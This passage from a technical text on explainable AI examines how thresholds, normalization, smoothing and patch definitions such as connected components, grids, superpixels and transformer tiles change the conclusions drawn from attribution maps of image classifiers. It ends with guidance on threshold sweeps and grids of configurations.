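Even a percentile threshold can fail to select a fixed area when pixels have tied scores. Grad-CAM sets negative scores to zero, so there may be many ties. If 80% of the pixels are zero, the 75th percentile is also zero.Qualifying pixels then cover the whole image if the rule is "at or above" the threshold, but only a fifth of it if the rule is "above".

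Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, saw a related effect with a method that applies a percentile threshold in every layer during the backward pass. Their maps barely changed between the 20th and 80th percentiles, which they suspect is because most of the scores inside the network are zero. The maps changed much more at higher percentiles. For photographs of a butterfly, thresholds between the 80th and 90th percentiles highlighted the butterfly along with flowers or grass, while those above the 95th left mainly the spots on its wings. The choice of percentile therefore affects whether the network appears to use the flowers.

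A threshold set as a share of the total relevance lets the mask's area vary, so it is better suited to testing whether relevance is concentrated in a small area. However, faint background relevance can make the mask much larger. Suppose a 224 × 224 image contains an object of 500 pixels that each score 1, and every other pixel scores 0.01. A mask with half the relevance covers 499 pixels, about 1% of the image, but a mask with 80% covers about 30,000 pixels, or 60%, because about half of the total relevance is in the background.

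### Absolute, automatic and null cut-offs

An absolute threshold keeps pixels with $R_p > c$, or $|R_p| > c$, for a fixed number $c$. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2019) applied one to LRP maps in *A Two-stream End-to-End Deep Learning Network for Recognizing Atypical Visual Attention*. Their network distinguished 20 people with autism from 19 without it, using 700 photographs and records of where each person looked. They called a pixel important if its absolute relevance exceeded 0.0029. On average, these pixels held 75% of the summed relevance. They took the 300 most informative photographs, selected the 100 with the highest total relevance, and identified 11 types of feature that often contained important pixels, including faces, hands and upper bodies.

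The 75% figure makes the cut-off seem less arbitrary, but it is an average, so the share may be much higher or lower in a single photograph. We also cannot tell from it how much of the image was kept. The paper does not specify whether the sums are signed, which matters because signed shares can fall outside 0 to 100%. In the map (5, −4, 2) from the three-pixel network, the first pixel's signed share is 167%. A lower cut-off would add pixels and might add feature types to the list of 11.

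The number 0.0029 also has no meaning outside this network and image size. Doubling an image's width and height spreads the same relevance over four times as many pixels, so the typical score falls to a quarter. A more confident prediction raises the scores, since LRP starts with a larger logit.

Automatic methods derive the cut-off from the scores themselves. Otsu's method, which *SHAMSUL* (2023) applies to heatmaps of chest X-rays, tries every possible cut-off and chooses the one that maximizes

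$$w_0 w_1 (\mu_0 - \mu_1)^2,$$

where $w_0$ and $w_1$ are the fractions of pixels below and above the cut-off, and $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are their mean scores. For the six pixels, keeping only the first gives a value of 5, while keeping two gives 4.5 and keeping three gives 4, so one pixel remains. Otsu's method assumes that the scores form two groups. Unless all scores are equal, it will find a split even in pure noise, so its result is not evidence that a distinct region exists.

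A cut-off from a null distribution asks whether a score is higher than one would expect without a real signal. The analyst computes maps under a condition that removes the signal, for instance with networks trained on shuffled labels, and sets $c$ so that only a fraction $a$ of the null scores exceed it:

$$P(R^{\text{null}} > c) = a.$$

With $a = 0.05$, about 2,500 pixels of a 224 × 224 map would pass by chance. A stricter version records the highest score in each null map and uses the value that only 5% of these maxima exceed. Either way, the analyst fixes the rate of false alarms, and the mask can be empty. But a score above chance may not be large enough to matter, and the result depends on the choice of null. In the randomization tests, some methods highlighted the outline of an object even when the network was random. This can raise the cut-off above the scores of a region that the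 trained network uses.

The table shows how many of the six pixels each threshold keeps, with an absolute cut-off of 4.5 as an example.

| Threshold | Original scores | Top score raised to 30 | All scores doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the maximum | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Top third | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Half the relevance | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Absolute cut-off of 4.5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Otsu's method | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### Processing before the cut

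Several steps change the scores before thresholding. One is pooling over colour channels, where scores with opposite signs can cancel. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) found no consensus on how to pool and tried ten methods. A squared norm worked best when measuring the share of relevance inside the correct object, and the largest absolute channel score worked best when measuring the share of top-ranked pixels inside it.

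Squaring helps with the first measure partly because it increases the top pixel's share of the relevance without changing the order of the pixels. The six scores become 100, 36, 25, 16, 9 and 4, so the top pixel's share rises from 33% to 53%. A top-third threshold still keeps two pixels, but thresholds at half the maximum and half the total relevance now keep only one each.

Taking absolute values can bring evidence against the class into the mask. If the last of the six scores is −7 instead of 2, setting negative values to zero leaves the pixels scoring 10 and 6 as the top third. Taking absolute values instead selects the pixels scoring 10 and −7. Xie and colleagues' important pixels can therefore include some that count against the network's prediction.

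Smoothing can move a patch to a place that had no relevance. Suppose a row of five pixels has scores 0, 9, 0, 9 and 0, and each score is replaced with the average of itself and its two neighbours, counting anything beyond the ends as zero. The row becomes 3, 3, 6, 3 and 3. A cut-off of 5 now keeps only the middle pixel, whose original score was zero. Smoothing is reasonable when single pixels are too noisy to interpret, but the analyst should check that the patch contains relevance in the unsmoothed map.

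Two common formulas for normalization are

$$R'_p = \frac{R_p}{\max(R)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad R'_p = \frac{R_p - \min(R)}{\max(R) - \min(R)}.$$

With a cut-off of 0.5, maximum normalization keeps three of the original six pixels, and min-max normalization keeps two. If the last score changes from 2 to −10, maximum normalization still keeps three, but min-max normalization keeps five, because one pixel with strong evidence against the class raises the normalized scores of almost all the others.

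Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021), in *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, observed this on real images, where a few unusually low values made almost the whole image count as the object. They also showed that normalization can change which method scores higher. On a dataset of bird photographs, they compared ordinary class activation maps (CAM) with maps from networks trained on partly hidden images (HaS). CAM had a slightly higher localization score with min-max normalization (61.13 against 60.58), but HaS scored higher with maximum normalization (65.37 against 62.37). These scores are averages over three networks, and each uses the best cut-off for that case. The effect remains after tuning because the same cut-off has to work for all images, and normalization determines where it falls in each one.

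No normalization method was best in every case. Subtracting the minimum and then dividing by the 90th percentile instead of the maximum limits the influence of very bright pixels. For CAM, this raised the score on ImageNet from 62.36 to 63.57 but lowered it on OpenImages from 60.01 to 57.21.

The analyst must also decide whether to normalize each image's map separately or all maps in the dataset together. Suppose the highest score is 10 in one image and 2 in another, and the cutoff is 0.5 after normalization. Dividing each map by its own maximum gives both images a mask, but dividing both maps by 10 leaves the second mask empty. Separate normalization hides differences in strength between images. With joint normalization, one image with very high scores can shrink or erase the patches in all the others.

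### Thresholds tuned to the right answer

Researchers often judge masks by their overlap with a known object, and this overlap depends heavily on how many pixels the mask contains. If the mask has $K$ pixels and the object has $S$, then

$$\text{IoU} \le \frac{\min(K, S)}{\max(K, S)}.$$

A mask twice the size of the object cannot have an overlap score above 0.5, even if it covers the whole object. The appendix to *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) shows that the overlap for one map varies considerably with the number of pixels kept. The paper usually averages the colour channels, blurs the map, and then keeps as many pixels as the relevant object contains.

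Setting the threshold so that the mask matches the object's size can hide relevance elsewhere. In an invented example from the same appendix, a relevant object A covers 247 pixels that each score 1, the pixels of an irrelevant object B score 0.8, and the background scores 0.001. Keeping the top 247 pixels selects only A, so the overlap is 1 for A and 0 for B, even though B holds 24% of the relevance. A cut-off at half the maximum would keep both objects.

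The choice of a fixed cut-off can also change the ranking of attribution methods. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Aksoy, 2025) compared seven methods on 500 images of skin lesions. LIME, which hides segments of an image and fits a simple model to the changes in the prediction, ranked fourth with a cut-off of 0.3, second with 0.5 and first with 0.7. Its IoU with the lesion was 0.157 each time, while the other methods' scores fell as the cut-off rose. LIME's constant score suggests that its maps were already nearly binary before thresholding.

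One remedy is to tune the cut-off separately for each method. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020) recommends this because the best cut-offs differ widely between datasets and networks, and a fixed value can make a method look better when its maps are not. But tuning requires knowing the correct regions, which someone explaining a new prediction does not. According to *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024), tuning on the true boxes overestimates performance, while automatic thresholds underestimate it.

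In *Aligned explanations in neural networks* (Lobet and Chiaromonte, 2026), the comparison between two methods depends on threshold tuning. Lobet and Chiaromonte built networks called PiNets, which compute a weight for every pixel and sum the weighted pixels to make the prediction. They compared these weights with Grad-CAM maps on synthetic images, where the task was to detect triangles. They divided each model's maps by the highest value in the test set, then scored them by multiplying the share of triangle pixels detected by the share of other pixels correctly left out.

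Without a threshold, PiNets did considerably better than Grad-CAM, except for one deliberately simple version. Lobet and Chiaromonte then chose the threshold that maximized the score on the test set. After tuning, PiNets matched Grad-CAM only with additional training techniques or by averaging the maps of several networks. Fitting a single threshold to 1,000 images probably inflates the scores only slightly. The larger problem is that a user would need to know where the triangles are to tune the threshold this way. To address this, Lobet and Chiaromonte also measured how wide a range of thresholds reached a given score. For scores of at least 0.9, the range was much narrower for Grad-CAM, so a user without that knowledge would be more likely to miss it.

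Nguezet and colleagues went further and chose a separate percentile for every test image. For each brain scan, they tried the 70th to the 97th percentile and kept the one whose mask best matched the true tumour. The chosen values ranged from 71 to 96, so the masks initially covered between about 4% and 29% of the image. These areas partly reflect the size of the real tumour, because the procedure used its outline to choose the threshold. Even with this help, the best of three methods reached an average Dice score of only 0.384 (Dice is another overlap measure, which equals 1 for identical masks). The masks then determine which brain regions a language model describes in a diagnostic report. The procedure cannot choose a threshold for a new patient without a tumour outline.

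The cut-off does not always matter this much. *Fusion-CAM* (2026) removes weak scores from its maps and measures how much the model's confidence drops when the input contains only the highlighted parts. As the cut-off rose from 10% to 50%, the average drop on ImageNet grew from 13.25 to 15.72, but on a dataset of plant diseases it stayed between 6.17 and 6.25. The method combines its maps with others after the cut, which may reduce the cut-off's effect.

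### Measures without a threshold

The share of relevance inside a region, which Kohlbrenner and colleagues measured for object boxes, needs no threshold. The map must not contain negative scores, or the share may fall outside 0 to 1. In the example with objects A and B, the shares are 0.75 and 0.24, so B's relevance is no longer hidden. In simulations by Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, the relevance share showed that maps became less focused on the relevant object as more objects appeared in the image, a pattern that overlap largely missed.

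The share ignores how relevance is arranged within the object, as the four-pixel example showed. A few bright pixels outside the object can also lower the share sharply, and *CLEVR-XAI* accordingly found that it varied more between images than a rank-based measure did. A faint background can lower it too. In the earlier example of a 500-pixel object on a background scoring 0.01, the object's share is only 0.50, although the background would look almost black on a heatmap.

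The rank-based measure is the proportion of the $k$ top-scoring pixels that lie in the object, with $k$ taken from the object's true size. Extreme values have less effect on this measure, but it still contains a threshold.

Another approach, used by Aksoy, is to calculate the IoU at 19 cut-offs from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the resulting curve. This avoids choosing a single cut-off, but the result still depends on normalization. Suppose the object consists of the three highest-scoring of the six pixels. After division by the maximum, the average IoU over all cut-offs from 0 to 1 is 0.54. If the top score rises to 30, the average falls to 0.40, although the ranking is unchanged and the pixel whose score rose belongs to the object.

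The same dependence appears in real data. Kim, Choe and colleagues evaluated CAM on OpenImages with pixel-wise average precision, which covers all cut-offs, but the score still ranged from 57.21 to 61.37 depending on the normalization. This measure pools the pixels of all images, so it depends on how bright each image's map is relative to the others.

Relevance shares and overlap curves also compare the map with a region that someone has already drawn, so they do not show where a patch begins or ends.

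## What counts as a patch

Analysts must decide which pixels in an attribution map belong together as a patch. They usually use connected parts of a mask, cells of a fixed grid, superpixels (segments that an algorithm forms from similar neighbouring pixels), or the tiles that a vision transformer takes as its input tokens. LRP scores the pixels first, so the choice of patches only regroups existing scores. Methods that hide parts of the image and record the change in the output need the patches before they can calculate scores, so a different patch definition produces a different map.

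### Connected components

Two pixels belong to the same connected component if a path of neighbouring pixels inside the mask links them. Suppose a row of eight pixels has the scores

$$1,\ 5,\ 4,\ 2,\ 3,\ 6,\ 1,\ 0$$

and the mask keeps every pixel that scores at least the cut-off.

| Cut-off | Pixels kept | Scores in each patch | Number of patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5, 4, 2, 3, 6 | 1 |
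| 3 | 4 | 5, 4 and 3, 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 5, 4 and 6 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 and 6 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

As the cut-off rises, the area shrinks at every step, but the number of patches goes from one to two and back to one. Raising the cut-off splits a patch when it removes the low point between two peaks, and deletes a patch when it passes the patch's highest point. An analyst who cuts at 3 might report that the model focuses on two places, and one who cuts at 2 or 6 might report only one, even though the single patch covers most of the row at 2 and one pixel at 6. The patch count is therefore an unreliable measure of focus and means little without the area.

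In an image, the number of patches also depends on the neighbour rule. Some analysts require neighbours to share an edge (four neighbours per pixel), while others also accept pixels that touch at a corner (eight). A diagonal line of ten pixels is one patch if touching corners are enough and ten patches if they aren't. By default, SciPy's labelling function connects pixels only across shared edges, while scikit-image's also connects them at corners.

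A minimum patch size removes specks, but it can also remove the strongest evidence. At a cut-off of 4, a minimum of two pixels deletes the pixel that scores 6, the highest in the row. Gap closing fills narrow gaps by expanding the mask and then shrinking it. At a cut-off of 3, closing the one-pixel gap joins the two patches and adds a pixel that did not meet the cut-off. The order of these steps also matters. At a cut-off of 4, closing two-pixel gaps and then removing single pixels leaves one patch of five pixels. Removing single pixels first leaves only the pixels that score 5 and 4.

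Janouskova, Rigotti and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Assisted Labeling via Explainability for Visual Inspection of Civil Infrastructures*, use both steps to outline cracks and other damage in photographs of bridges. They cut Grad-CAM maps at 0.1, close gaps because thin cracks tend to break into pieces, and delete components below a minimum area. They chose the cut-off by its performance on validation images but set the gap closing and minimum area by eye. Setting these by eye is reasonable for their purpose because an engineer then accepts, corrects or rejects each outline. It would be a problem in a study of what the classifier uses, because settings that make patches look like whole cracks can hide that the classifier relies on only part of the crack.

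In *Improving 3D convolutional neural network comprehensibility via interactive visualization of relevance maps*, Dyrba, Hanzig and colleagues (2021) let the user choose two of these settings. Their network distinguishes people with Alzheimer's dementia or mild cognitive impairment from healthy people by their brain scans. A viewer overlays the LRP map on the scan, with one slider for the relevance threshold and another for the minimum cluster size. A cluster is a group of adjacent voxels (three-dimensional pixels) above the threshold, and the minimum size is meant to reduce visual noise from single voxels. Moving the threshold immediately redraws the clusters and updates a histogram of their sizes. The viewer also shows the volume of the selected cluster and the name of the brain region under the cursor.

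With the sliders, a doctor can see within seconds whether a cluster remains at a slightly higher threshold, which a printed heatmap cannot show. But the doctor can also easily stop at the setting where the map looks most like the expected disease. Anyone who publishes a picture from such a viewer should give both slider positions and describe how the map changes on either side of them.

### One score for each patch

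To rank patches, the analyst has to turn many pixel scores into one. For a patch $P$ with $n$ pixels, the usual options are the sum, the mean and the absolute mean:

$$S = \sum_{p \in P} R_p, \qquad M = \frac{S}{n}, \qquad A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{p \in P} |R_p|.$$

Summing the relevance in each patch suits LRP because LRP conserves relevance, so if patches cover the whole image without overlapping, their sums add up to the total. But sums favour large patches. A thousand pixels that score 0.1 each sum to 100, while twenty pixels that score 4 each sum to 80. The mean ranks the smaller patch higher, at 4 against 0.1, and tends to favour small patches around a high-scoring pixel.

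In the row of eight pixels, which patch ranks higher depends on both the threshold and the score, even though the map stays the same. At a cut-off of 4, the left patch (5 and 4) has the higher sum, 9 against 6, but the right patch (6) has the higher mean, 6 against 4.5. At a cut-off of 3, the right patch gains the pixel that scores 3, and the two patches tie on both measures. At a cut-off of 5, the right patch has the higher sum and the higher mean.

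Scores with opposite signs cancel in a patch's sum and mean but not in its absolute mean. In the three-pixel network, LRP-0 gave the scores 5, −4 and 2. If pixels 1 and 2 form one patch and pixel 3 another, the sums are 1 and 2, so pixel 3 ranks first. The absolute means are 4.5 and 2, so the pair ranks first. The sums match the effect of removing each patch. However, a reader could conclude from the pair's small sum that the network hardly uses these pixels, although each has a strong effect. A small sum with a large absolute mean can indicate opposing effects like these, but it can also indicate noise, because random positive and negative scores produce the same combination.

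The bias towards large patches does no harm when the outline is the same in every image. To validate their maps, Dyrba and colleagues summed relevance within a fixed atlas outline of the hippocampus, a region that shrinks in Alzheimer's disease. Every aligned scan has the same outline, so the mean would rank people in the same order as the sum. In one sample, the sum correlated with hippocampal volume (r = −0.87), so people with a smaller hippocampus tended to have more relevance there. But relevance in the whole brain also correlated with hippocampal volume (r = −0.62), so the relationship is only partly specific to the region. The correlation for the hippocampus also varied from −0.88 to −0.44 across ten models trained on different parts of the data.

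### Grid cells and sliding squares

A fixed grid avoids most of the settings that connected components require. All cells have the same area, so ranking them by total or mean relevance gives the same order, and the number of cells does not depend on a threshold. The analyst still has to choose the cell size and the offset (where the first cell starts).

Dividing the row of eight pixels into cells of two gives sums of 6, 6, 9 and 1, and the top cell contains the right peak (3 and 6). If the grid moves by one pixel, the complete cells have sums of 9, 5 and 7, and the top cell contains the left peak (5 and 4). Cells of four pixels, starting at the first pixel, have sums of 12 and 10, so the top cell again contains the left peak. An analyst who reports only the top cell could therefore name either peak.

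Occlusion methods slide a square across the image and record how much the prediction changes at each position. Small steps between positions make the offset matter less, but the square's size still matters a great deal. *SAM* tested this on four classifiers (GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and a version of each trained to resist small adversarial pixel changes), using 1,735 ImageNet photographs that all four classified correctly. When the square's width changed from 29 pixels to 5, 17, 41 or 53, the average SSIM of the maps was between 0.62 and 0.82, depending on the classifier.

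The best size for the square that hides part of the image depends on the size of the evidence, which the analyst usually does not know in advance. In tests with a picture of a tennis ball on a blank background, the ball was first 19 pixels wide, and larger squares produced larger patches until the patch was bigger than the ball. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, squares of up to 29 pixels produced blank maps because they hid too little of the ball to change the prediction.

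Changing the width by one pixel can shift conclusions about an object's location even when the maps look almost the same. Widths of 52 and 54 pixels gave maps nearly identical to those at 53, with an average SSIM of at least 0.92. But for the two ordinary classifiers, the standard deviation of the error in locating the object was about a quarter of the mean (0.093 against 0.352 for GoogLeNet, and 0.118 against 0.465 for ResNet-50). The paper's text gives this as about 10% of the mean, which does not match its table.

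The shape of the hidden region can also affect the shape of the results. Dyrba and colleagues moved a 30 mm cube through one healthy person's scan and halved the intensity inside it to imitate tissue loss. The total relevance in the scan was highest when the cube just touched an important region, so the results formed a ring around that region. They suspect that the network responds more to thinning than to an even loss of volume. Since the map records each result at the cube's centre, a patch cut from it would lie beside the important tissue.

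### Contradictory maps of the same flood

In *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, Schlegel and Hänsch (2026) hid regions of 512 × 512 pixel satellite radar images from a network that marks flooded areas, varying the regions' size and shape and what replaced them. They replaced one region at a time and measured how much the probability of water fell across the area the network had marked as water, excluding the replaced region. This drop is the region's score, which is positive if the region supported the prediction and negative if it interfered. The regions were squares 8, 32 or 128 pixels wide, with or without overlap, or superpixels of similar size.

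A 128-pixel square covers a sixteenth of the image. Larger regions received higher scores simply because replacing more of the image changes the prediction more, so an absolute threshold chosen for one size cannot be used for another.

Squares and superpixels of similar size had scores in a similar range, but the scores for the same place could differ. A large square over a narrow river also covers the banks, so its score mixes the effects of water and land, which can't be separated afterwards. A superpixel that follows the river largely avoids this. Small squares show more detail than large ones, but their scores are low and they require many more calculations. Schlegel and Hänsch judged the effects of size and shape by eye, so the study does not show how often these effects would change a conclusion.

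They tested the replacement more systematically, with 32-pixel squares and five kinds of content. When they filled the squares with the lowest value in the image channel, most of the relevance fell on the background. Water reflects little radar back to the satellite, so this replacement puts something resembling water on dry land. With the average background value, the result depended on the scene. In one group of images with a lot of water, the water supported the prediction and the background interfered with it, while in another such group the water interfered and the background hardly mattered. Random values from the surroundings and patches from other images gave maps similar to those from the average background value. Shuffling the pixels inside each square mainly highlighted the shoreline.

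It makes more sense to read each of these maps as the effect of a particular change, such as adding false water or breaking up a shoreline, than as a record of which parts of the image the network uses. The maps contradict one another if they are all read in the second way.

Schlegel and Hänsch also ran a deletion test. When a map ranked water first, the overlap between predicted and true water fell quickly, in one group to about 0.3 after the first 30% of regions were deleted. When a map ranked background first, the overlap stayed high until the test reached the water. They conclude that maps that rank water first fit the network better. But the test replaces water with the average background value, and the formula they print scores the whole water area, including pixels already replaced. This design almost guarantees that deleting water first lowers the score, which weakens the evidence.

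### Superpixels

LIME usually hides random combinations of superpixels. Its linear model has one weight per superpixel, and every pixel in the superpixel gets that weight as its score. The segmentation algorithm therefore determines the outlines in a LIME map, and the classifier affects only the colours.

Two common algorithms, SLIC and Quickshift, both group pixels by colour and position. SLIC starts from a chosen number of centres, while Quickshift takes a kernel size and a maximum distance, and its number of segments then depends on the image. According to *LIMEcraft* (2021), noise in an image can produce segments of very different sizes, which changes the areas that LIME marks as relevant. Uneven sizes also make it misleading to sum a finished LIME map over its pixels. A segment of 5,000 pixels with a weight of 0.2 totals 1,000, while a segment of 500 pixels with a weight of 0.5 totals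 only 250, although hiding the smaller segment has the larger estimated effect.

In *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024) explain networks that detect a fungal infection and husk damage in images of barley grains. For the same grain and the same network, LIME gave different maps with two different segmentations. They show this in a single example and do not measure the difference. For their main experiments, they tried many segmentations and chose a quickshift setting that consistently divided the grain into several smaller parts and kept the whole background as one segment. With that setting, LIME cannot show that a particular part of the background matters. This is harmless here because they had already masked the background, but it would be a problem in a search for shortcuts.

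Tětková and colleagues' results show that a patch definition can favour certain methods in a test. LIME and SHAP, which score segments, did best when the test replaced whole segments, but methods that score pixels did better when it replaced single pixels. The researchers suggest this may be because the units of the method matched the units of the test.

In *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019) compared four segmentation algorithms on biological images and found that the areas LIME selected varied strongly between them. Agreement with the regions a human had marked was lowest for Quickshift and highest for Compact-Watershed. Such agreement shows that an explanation is plausible to a person, but not that it is faithful to the model.

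In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) ran LIME repeatedly on scanned invoices, budgets and forms, hiding new random combinations of segments each time. They measured agreement between runs by the rank correlation of segment scores. They also used a deletion test, where a low score is good, and an insertion test, where segments are added back from most to least important and a high score is good.

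| Segmentation | Agreement between runs | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Boxes around text | 0.933 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes with a 4 × 4 grid | 0.843 | 0.522 | 0.133 |
| Text boxes with a 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

The 4 × 4 grid was the most repeatable, but the text boxes did better on the other two tests. Part of the grid's stability probably comes from having only 16 cells, since estimating 16 weights with LIME takes fewer samples than estimating several hundred. Agreement also fell steadily as the grid around the text boxes became finer. A repeatable ranking of large cells may therefore be a poor indicator of whether the cells isolate the evidence. Text boxes exposed the classifier's reliance on document identification codes, a known shortcut in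 this dataset that superpixels often obscured.

Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, reached a similar conclusion for ordinary photographs. They tested over 300 combinations of segmentation, sampling and scoring formula on 1,000 ImageNet images, including a 7 × 7 grid and SLIC with 49 centres. Segmentation had a significant effect on faithfulness, as did smoothing, which blends scores across the borders between segments. The scoring formula mattered little when there were enough samples, but more when there were few. With at least 4,000 random samples, the formulas of LIME, SHAP and two other methods scored between 24.0 and 25.8. With 50 samples, LIME and SHAP fell to 6.8 and the other two to 16.0.

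### Averages that hide unstable maps

LIME can also give a different map when only the random seed changes, because the seed determines which combinations of segments are hidden. In *SAM*, maps from five seeds with 50 superpixels had an average SSIM of only 0.56 for ResNet-50 and 0.59 for GoogLeNet. Using 1,000 samples instead of 500 also changed the maps. SmoothGrad was sensitive to the number of noisy copies it averages. The average SSIM between maps from 50 copies and maps from 100 to 800 copies was 0.64 for GoogLeNet and 0.79 for ResNet-50, but over 0.96 for the versions trained to resist adversarial changes.

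A similarity measure that compares the directions of edges in the maps made LIME look much more stable. *SAM* attributes the high values to the segment outlines, which stay the same from one seed to the next. Two LIME maps can therefore score as similar because they share outlines, even if they rank the segments differently.

Dataset averages hid much of this instability in individual maps. For GoogLeNet, the localization error of a single LIME map had an average standard deviation of 0.146 across seeds. If the changes in different images are independent, averaging over 1,735 images divides this by about 42, to 0.0035.

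The number of superpixels changed LIME's average insertion score 130.5 times as much as the seed did, presumably because it pushes the scores of many images in the same direction. A comparison of average scores would show this effect but almost none of the seed's. Someone who explains a single prediction has to check both by running LIME on that image with several seeds and several numbers of superpixels.

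### Input tokens

A vision transformer divides its input image into a grid of tiles. ViT-B/16, for example, divides an image of 224 × 224 pixels into 196 tiles of 16 × 16 pixels. The analyst can add up the LRP scores in each tile and treat each tile as a patch, or join neighbouring tiles whose totals exceed a threshold. Each tile covers about 0.5% of the image, so a minimum patch size of two tiles can exclude a small object entirely.

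Cropping determines where the tile borders fall, even though the analyst does not choose the tile size. Suppose a small object has a total relevance of 8 and the threshold is 3. If the object lies within one tile, that tile scores 8 and stays in the mask. If it lies where four tiles meet, each may score 2, and the object drops out of the mask. Moving the crop by a few pixels tests for this, but it also changes the network's input and may change the prediction. Many vision transformers also have a class token, which collects information for the prediction but has no position in the image, so any relevance it receives is missing from the tiles.

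An input token contains only the pixels of its tile, but a token in a later layer can contain information from the whole image, so drawing its score at the matching place in the image can be misleading. Convolutional networks have a similar problem. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2023) found it in ProtoTree, a network that classifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training images. To show the matching part, ProtoTree's standard code finds the best position on a coarse late-layer grid and enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph.

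With this procedure, 51.9% of the patches in test images appeared to lie on the background (less than 5% of the patch overlapped the bird). When Xu-Darme and colleagues traced the similarity score back to the pixels with a variant of LRP, the figure fell to 0.5%, and the new patches also did better in a deletion test. The network's apparent reliance on the background came almost entirely from how the code drew the patches. The difference was much smaller for a related network, ProtoPNet with a ResNet-50 base (8.8% against 8.0%). The photographs used with that network were cropped around the bird, so even a badly placed patch was likely to land on it.

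## Threshold sweeps and grids of configurations

An analyst can test how much the conclusions depend on the threshold, propagation rule or patch definition by repeating the analysis with different ones. A threshold sweep varies only the threshold, while a grid of configurations varies several of these choices together.

### How to run a sweep

1. State the conclusion as a number and say which values would refute it. "The model focuses on the lesion" could become "more than half of the mask lies inside the lesion".
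2. Fix the range of thresholds before computing any results, and give a reason for both ends. A mask that covers most of the image is of little use, and neither is one with only two or three pixels.
3. Compute the number at each threshold and record the mask's area next to it.
4. Report the whole curve, the range over which the conclusion holds, and every threshold at which it reverses.

An analyst who chooses the range of a threshold sweep after seeing the results can leave out the thresholds at which the conclusion fails. For example, a conclusion that holds only between 0.3 and 0.5 looks robust if the sweep covers only that range.

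Averaging over a threshold sweep can hide a change in which method scores higher. In Aksoy's comparison on skin lesions, XRAI, which scores image regions using Integrated Gradients, had a 31% larger area under the overlap curve than LIME (0.184 against 0.141). LIME's overlap with the lesion stayed at 0.157, while XRAI's was higher at cut-offs of 0.3 (0.278) and 0.5 (0.233) but slightly lower at 0.7 (0.148). Someone who needs small masks and therefore cuts at 0.7 would do no better with XRAI.

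A summary can also create a spurious difference. Aksoy reports that LIME's area under the curve is 10% lower than its overlap at each of three thresholds, and that this difference is statistically significant. The difference arises only because the thresholds cover a range of 0.9 and Aksoy does not divide the area by that width ($0.9 \times 0.1565 = 0.1409$). Aksoy also warns that the threshold can alter rankings by over 200 percentage points, but that figure comes from plain Integrated Gradients, which ranked last at thresholds of both 0.3 and 0.7 even though its overlap fell from 0.090 to 0.020 between them.

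Because the best threshold can differ between images, an average curve can stay flat while results improve for some images and worsen for others. *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025) draws boxes around targets in radar images, and the best of three thresholds differed from image to image. In one image, a cut at 45% of the maximum gave a good box, while a cut at 30% included too much background. Reporting the share of images in which the conclusion holds at each threshold would show this variation.

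### A sweep on the three-pixel maps

In the three-pixel network, LRP-0 gave the map (5, −4, 2) and the positive-only rule gave (1, 0, 2). Suppose an analyst checks whether the two rules mark the same pixels by computing the intersection over union of their masks. Each mask keeps the pixels that score at least a fraction $t$ of the map's own maximum, with $t$ above zero. In the LRP-0 map, pixel 3 has 2/5 of the maximum, so it drops out when $t$ exceeds 0.4. Pixel 1 has half the maximum in the positive-only map and drops out when $t$ exceeds 0.5.

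| Threshold $t$ | LRP-0 keeps | Positive-only rule keeps | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.4 | Pixels 1 and 3 | Pixels 1 and 3 | 1 |
| Above 0.4, up to 0.5 | Pixel 1 | Pixels 1 and 3 | 0.5 |
| Above 0.5 | Pixel 1 | Pixel 3 | 0 |

The average overlap is $0.4 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.45$, although the masks share about half their pixels in only a tenth of the threshold range. They are identical in 40% of the range and share no pixels in the other 50%.

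A sweep under LRP-0 alone would keep pixel 1 in the mask at every threshold, so its importance would look robust. A sweep under the positive-only rule would give the same result for pixel 3. Both sweeps are correct, but neither can show that the rules disagree, because each holds the rule fixed.

### Changing several choices together

A grid of configurations combines every rule with every threshold and every patch definition. The small grid below shows which patch ranks first in the same two maps. The analyst either treats each pixel as a patch or joins pixels 1 and 2 and scores the joined patch by its sum or absolute mean.

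| Patches and score | LRP-0 | Positive-only rule |
|---|---|---|
| Single pixels | Pixel 1 | Pixel 3 |
| Pixels 1 and 2 joined, sum | Pixel 3 | Pixel 3 |
| Pixels 1 and 2 joined, absolute mean | Pixels 1 and 2 | Pixel 3 |

Suppose an analyst starts with the positive-only rule and the sum as the score. Changing only the rule, or only the score to the absolute mean, leaves pixel 3 in first place, but changing both puts pixels 1 and 2 first. Varying one choice at a time, as many sensitivity analyses do, would therefore miss a reversal that appears in the full grid.

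Joining pixels 1 and 2 and adding their signed scores also removes the disagreement in the threshold sweep, because both maps then become (1, 2).

Grids take little compute for LRP because thresholds and patch definitions reuse each rule's scores. Eight rules, ten thresholds and three patch definitions make 240 configurations but require only eight maps per image.

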